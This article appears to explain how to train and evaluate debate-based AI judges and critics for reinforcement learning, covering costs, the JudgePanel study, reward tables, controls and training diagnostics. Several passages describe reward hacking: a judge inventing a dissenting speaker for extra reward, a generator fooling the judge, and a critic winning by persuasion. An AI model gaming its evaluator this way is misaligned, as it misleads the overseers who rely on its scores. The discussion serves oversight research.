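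Simulated training can screen out poor designs, but it can be expensive. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is about a cent per call, and nearly all of the 52,550 calls per question were for rebuttals. At that rate, ten solutions with five critiques each and no rebuttals would cost about 60 cents per question, or $60 for a pilot on 100 questions.

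### Training one judge to deliberate alone

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out a whole panel discussion and then give a verdict. They started with a real panel of large models, which compared 20,000 pairs of chatbot responses that people had already labelled. Each panel member gave a verdict and a confidence score. If the members disagreed, they discussed the pair, and if that didn't settle it, a final judge decided. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,700 transcripts in which the panel's verdict matched the human label, and trained the small model to imitate them.

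Checking for a right verdict is a weak filter for good reasoning, as one printed transcript shows. The panel compares two Python programs, and one speaker switches to the better program after hearing that the other miscounts the bits of negative numbers. But the worse program checks for negative numbers before it counts, so that error can't happen. Its real fault is a missing comparison, which makes it return 1 for the inputs 5 and 5, for which the task is impossible. The transcript would pass the filter even though the speaker changed its verdict largely because of a false argument.

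Reinforcement learning then rewards the small judge for four things.

| Reward | Values |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 for a right verdict. For a wrong one, 0.7 if the last majority was right, 0.5 if only the first majority was, 0.3 if only a minority began with the right answer, otherwise 0 |
| Discussion | 1 for a right verdict that was unanimous from the start or followed a change of mind; 0.3 for a discussion that changed no verdict or ended wrongly; 0.2 for skipping a needed discussion; 0 for unanimous error |
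| Efficiency | 1 for a right, unanimous verdict without discussion; 0.8 if discussion corrected the verdict; 0.3 for other right verdicts; −0.3 if discussion overturned a right majority; 0 for other errors |
| Format | A weighted share of the required parts |

One model writes all the speakers, so it can stage a disagreement. A unanimous wrong verdict earns nothing for outcome or discussion, but the same verdict earns 0.3 for outcome and 0.3 for discussion if one speaker started with the right answer and a discussion followed. When the judge is unsure of the verdict, it can therefore earn more reward by inventing a dissenter.

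The weight $w$ of each reward changes every five steps. If the average reward $\bar R$ is below its target $\rho$, the new weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,w + 0.7\,w\,\big(1 + 0.5(\rho - \bar R)\big).$$

An outcome reward with a weight of 5, a target of 0.95 and an average of 0.75 gets a new weight of 5.35. When the average is above the target, the factor is 0.1 instead of 0.5, so weights rise faster than they fall.

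The table shows how accurately the 14-billion-parameter model picked the better response after different kinds of training.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Human labels only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| One model's reasoning | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Majority vote of independent verdicts | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Panel discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 87.5 |

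The judge scored 5.2 points higher on RM-Bench when trained on discussions than when trained on independent verdicts, although part of this gain may come from the longer text it learned to write. The small judge beat specialised judges of up to 70 billion parameters on all four benchmarks. The full panel was still better, with 94.5 per cent on RewardBench, but took 2.9 minutes per 100 verdicts, compared with 1.5 for the small judge.

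Qian and colleagues also argue that the simulated discussions are real deliberation. When a speaker changed its verdict, the final verdict was right 91.0 per cent of the time on RewardBench, which they compare with 50 per cent for random changes. The better comparison is the judge's overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent. The final verdict was about as accurate when a speaker changed its verdict as when none did, which is mild evidence of deliberation only if the pairs with changes were harder.

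Training took about 24 hours on eight H200 processors. At the $6 per processor-hour that Arcadia's figures imply, this comes to about $1,150, excluding the cost of the original panel. That is reasonable if many runs use the judge, but Qian and colleagues did not train a policy on its verdicts. The judge's weights are fixed, so its weaknesses are too. It also compares pairs of responses, a format that DeepMind's policy learned to exploit faster than single verdicts.

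### Controls for a claim of benefit

Much of debate's apparent advantage comes from using more compute. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three debaters over three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests, averaged over 23 models. A majority vote over nine independent answers erased the advantage on two of the tests and beat debate by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with a vote at six token budgets, and the difference never exceeded 0.7 points or the margin of error. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model scored 60.7 per cent on difficult general-knowledge questions after a debate of 17,401 tokens, and 66.7 per cent with 619 tokens when the prompt just told it to work carefully.

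*MADIAVE* (2025) is one exception. When GPT-4o inferred unstated attributes of products, debate reached 87.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 for a vote using the same number of calls (ten). But the same number of calls takes more compute in a debate, because debaters also read one another's messages. Arcadia Alignment instead matched the number of tokens by giving the generator a longer reasoning budget. Debate stayed ahead on programming problems and grid puzzles but fell behind on formal proofs.

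All these comparisons concern answers or selection among answers. A claim about training needs the same controls with the policy trained in each one.

| Control | What to change | What it means if the control does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge, equal compute | Spend the critic's budget on more verdicts or solutions | The extra compute explains the gain |
| Majority vote | Collect as many answers or verdicts, with no exchange | Independent samples are enough |
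| Personas without debate | Hide the personas' statements from one another | The viewpoints help, not the arguments |
| Debate without personas | Keep the exchange and remove the identities | The personas add nothing |
| Frozen critic | Train only the generator | The critic needs no training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate the texts that the debate marked as better | The policy doesn't need reinforcement learning |

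In the cost table, a two-turn debate with one verdict costs $0.95 more per step than a single judge. With that extra money, the single judge could give about six verdicts per answer instead of one, or the policy could write 17 solutions per problem instead of eight. Both are worth trying, because extra verdicts don't correct a judge's fixed preferences. All the runs should use the same learning rate.

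Running debate and six controls with three random seeds each takes 21 runs, which would cost less than $3,800 at $179 per run. A developer who can afford only two controls for a critic-and-judge design should choose the single judge with equal compute and the frozen critic, since they test whether the two largest expenses are worthwhile.

### What to watch during training

The most important measurement is the generator's accuracy on held-out questions with known answers. Confirming a small gain requires many questions. With 500 questions and 75 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is nearly 4 points, about twice DeepMind's improvement in peak accuracy. Asking every version of the policy the same questions and comparing their answers question by question reduces the margin.

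The answer key can be wrong. While running debates on a programming benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests, and built a corrected version. If the critic, the judge and a careful reader all disagree with the key, it makes sense to check the key before concluding that the judge is wrong.

Besides judge MCC, the developer should plot the judge's two kinds of error separately. A rising share of accepted wrong answers suggests that the generator is fooling the judge, and a rising share of rejected right answers suggests that the critic is. Output length is a useful early warning because measuring it requires no labels, and it would have exposed DeepMind's unrestricted critic. The length of the judge's own replies is harder to interpret, because the handicapped judge's replies became shorter in every format, including the one with the most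 stable verdicts.

The generator's win rate against the current critic is a poor measure of progress, because it can stay level while both improve. Cross-play avoids this by pitting checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) from different stages of training against each other. Arnesen and colleagues measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other checkpoints. Kenton and colleagues later presented cross-play win rates as a heatmap, with generator checkpoints in the columns, critic checkpoints in the rows and the generator's win rate as the colour. This invented example has the same layout.

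| | Generator at 20% of training | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critic at 20%** | 62% | 71% | 72% |
| **Critic at 40%** | 54% | 63% | 64% |
| **Critic at 60%** | 54% | 62% | 63% |

The generator's win rate barely changes along the diagonal, where the generator and critic come from the same checkpoint, rising from 62 to 63 per cent. But along the top row, its win rate against a fixed critic rises by 9 points between 20 and 40 per cent of training and then levels off. Down the first column, later critics lower a fixed generator's win rate by 8 points before the critic stops improving. In DeepMind's heatmap, the generator stopped improving at about the point where its accuracy levelled off, well after the critic had stopped.

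Cross-play can also reveal cycling, in which a debater learns to beat its current opponent but forgets how to beat earlier ones. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles, but they only matched checkpoints no more than 5 per cent of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle. For a small model, a full grid of ten checkpoints with 200 stored solutions from each takes 20,000 critiques and verdicts, which cost about $25 at the MATS prices. However, the judge decides every match, so a debater can win more matches by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

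### Tasks without known answers

Without an answer key, a developer can use a stronger judge, which plays no part in training, to score a sample of responses from each checkpoint. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, the policy has probably started to exploit the training judge. If both rise, the answers may be better, or both judges may be overrating the same confident tone. Shared errors are less likely if the two judges come from different developers. Choosing the final checkpoint by the stronger judge's score favours whatever that judge overrates, so the final check needs another judge or a person who had no part in the choice.

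People can audit a random sample of answers, including some the judge rejected, since it may have rejected correct ones. The auditors should not see the judge's verdicts or the critiques until they have reached their own verdicts. Auditing is slow, and a polished answer can mislead people too.

As a cheaper supplement, the developer can take good answers, plant a known mistake in half of them, and count how many mistakes the judge catches with and without the critic. This test is limited because planted mistakes are usually cruder than the ones a policy learns to hide.

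### An acceptance checklist

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write data-analysis programs. Most requests have no tests, but 1,000 held-out tasks do. The developer writes down the requirements before training. The debate has two turns. The runs rank in the same order with all three random seeds, and the table uses the middle one.

| Check | Requirement | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
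| Accuracy against a single judge with equal compute | Gain clearly above zero | 78.4% against 74.9%: +3.5 points (interval 0.9 to 6.1) | Yes |
| Accuracy against a frozen critic | Gain clearly above zero | 78.4% against 77.6%: +0.8 points (−1.5 to 3.1) | No |
| Stability | Final accuracy within 1 point of the peak | Peak 78.9% | Yes |
| Wrong answers accepted | Rise of at most 5 points | 22% to 24% | Yes |
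| Right answers rejected | Rise of at most 5 points | 9% to 21% | No |
| Length of the generator's explanations | Rise of at most 25% | 210 to 240 words | Yes |
| Cross-play in the second half of training | Final generator's win rate changes by at most 3 points between the midway and final critics | 75% against the midway critic, 67% against the final one | No |
| Audit of accepted programs without tests | Error rate clearly below 10% | 12 errors in 200: 6% (3.5 to 10.2) | Not yet |

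The generator writes better programs than the one from the single-judge run, so it has learned something from the debate. The problem is the critic, which won more and more debates in the second half of training. By the end, the judge was rejecting more than twice as large a share of right answers as at the start. Judge MCC fell from 0.69 to 0.48, and the generator's improvement explains only about 0.03 of that 0.21 drop.

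Since training the critic did not clearly improve accuracy, the developer should put the frozen-critic version through the same checks and prefer it if it passes. The audit of that version should cover 400 programs, because 24 errors in 400 would put the upper end of the interval at 8.8 per cent. If the frozen critic begins to miss more wrong answers in a longer run, it would be worth training the critic again with a tighter word limit.
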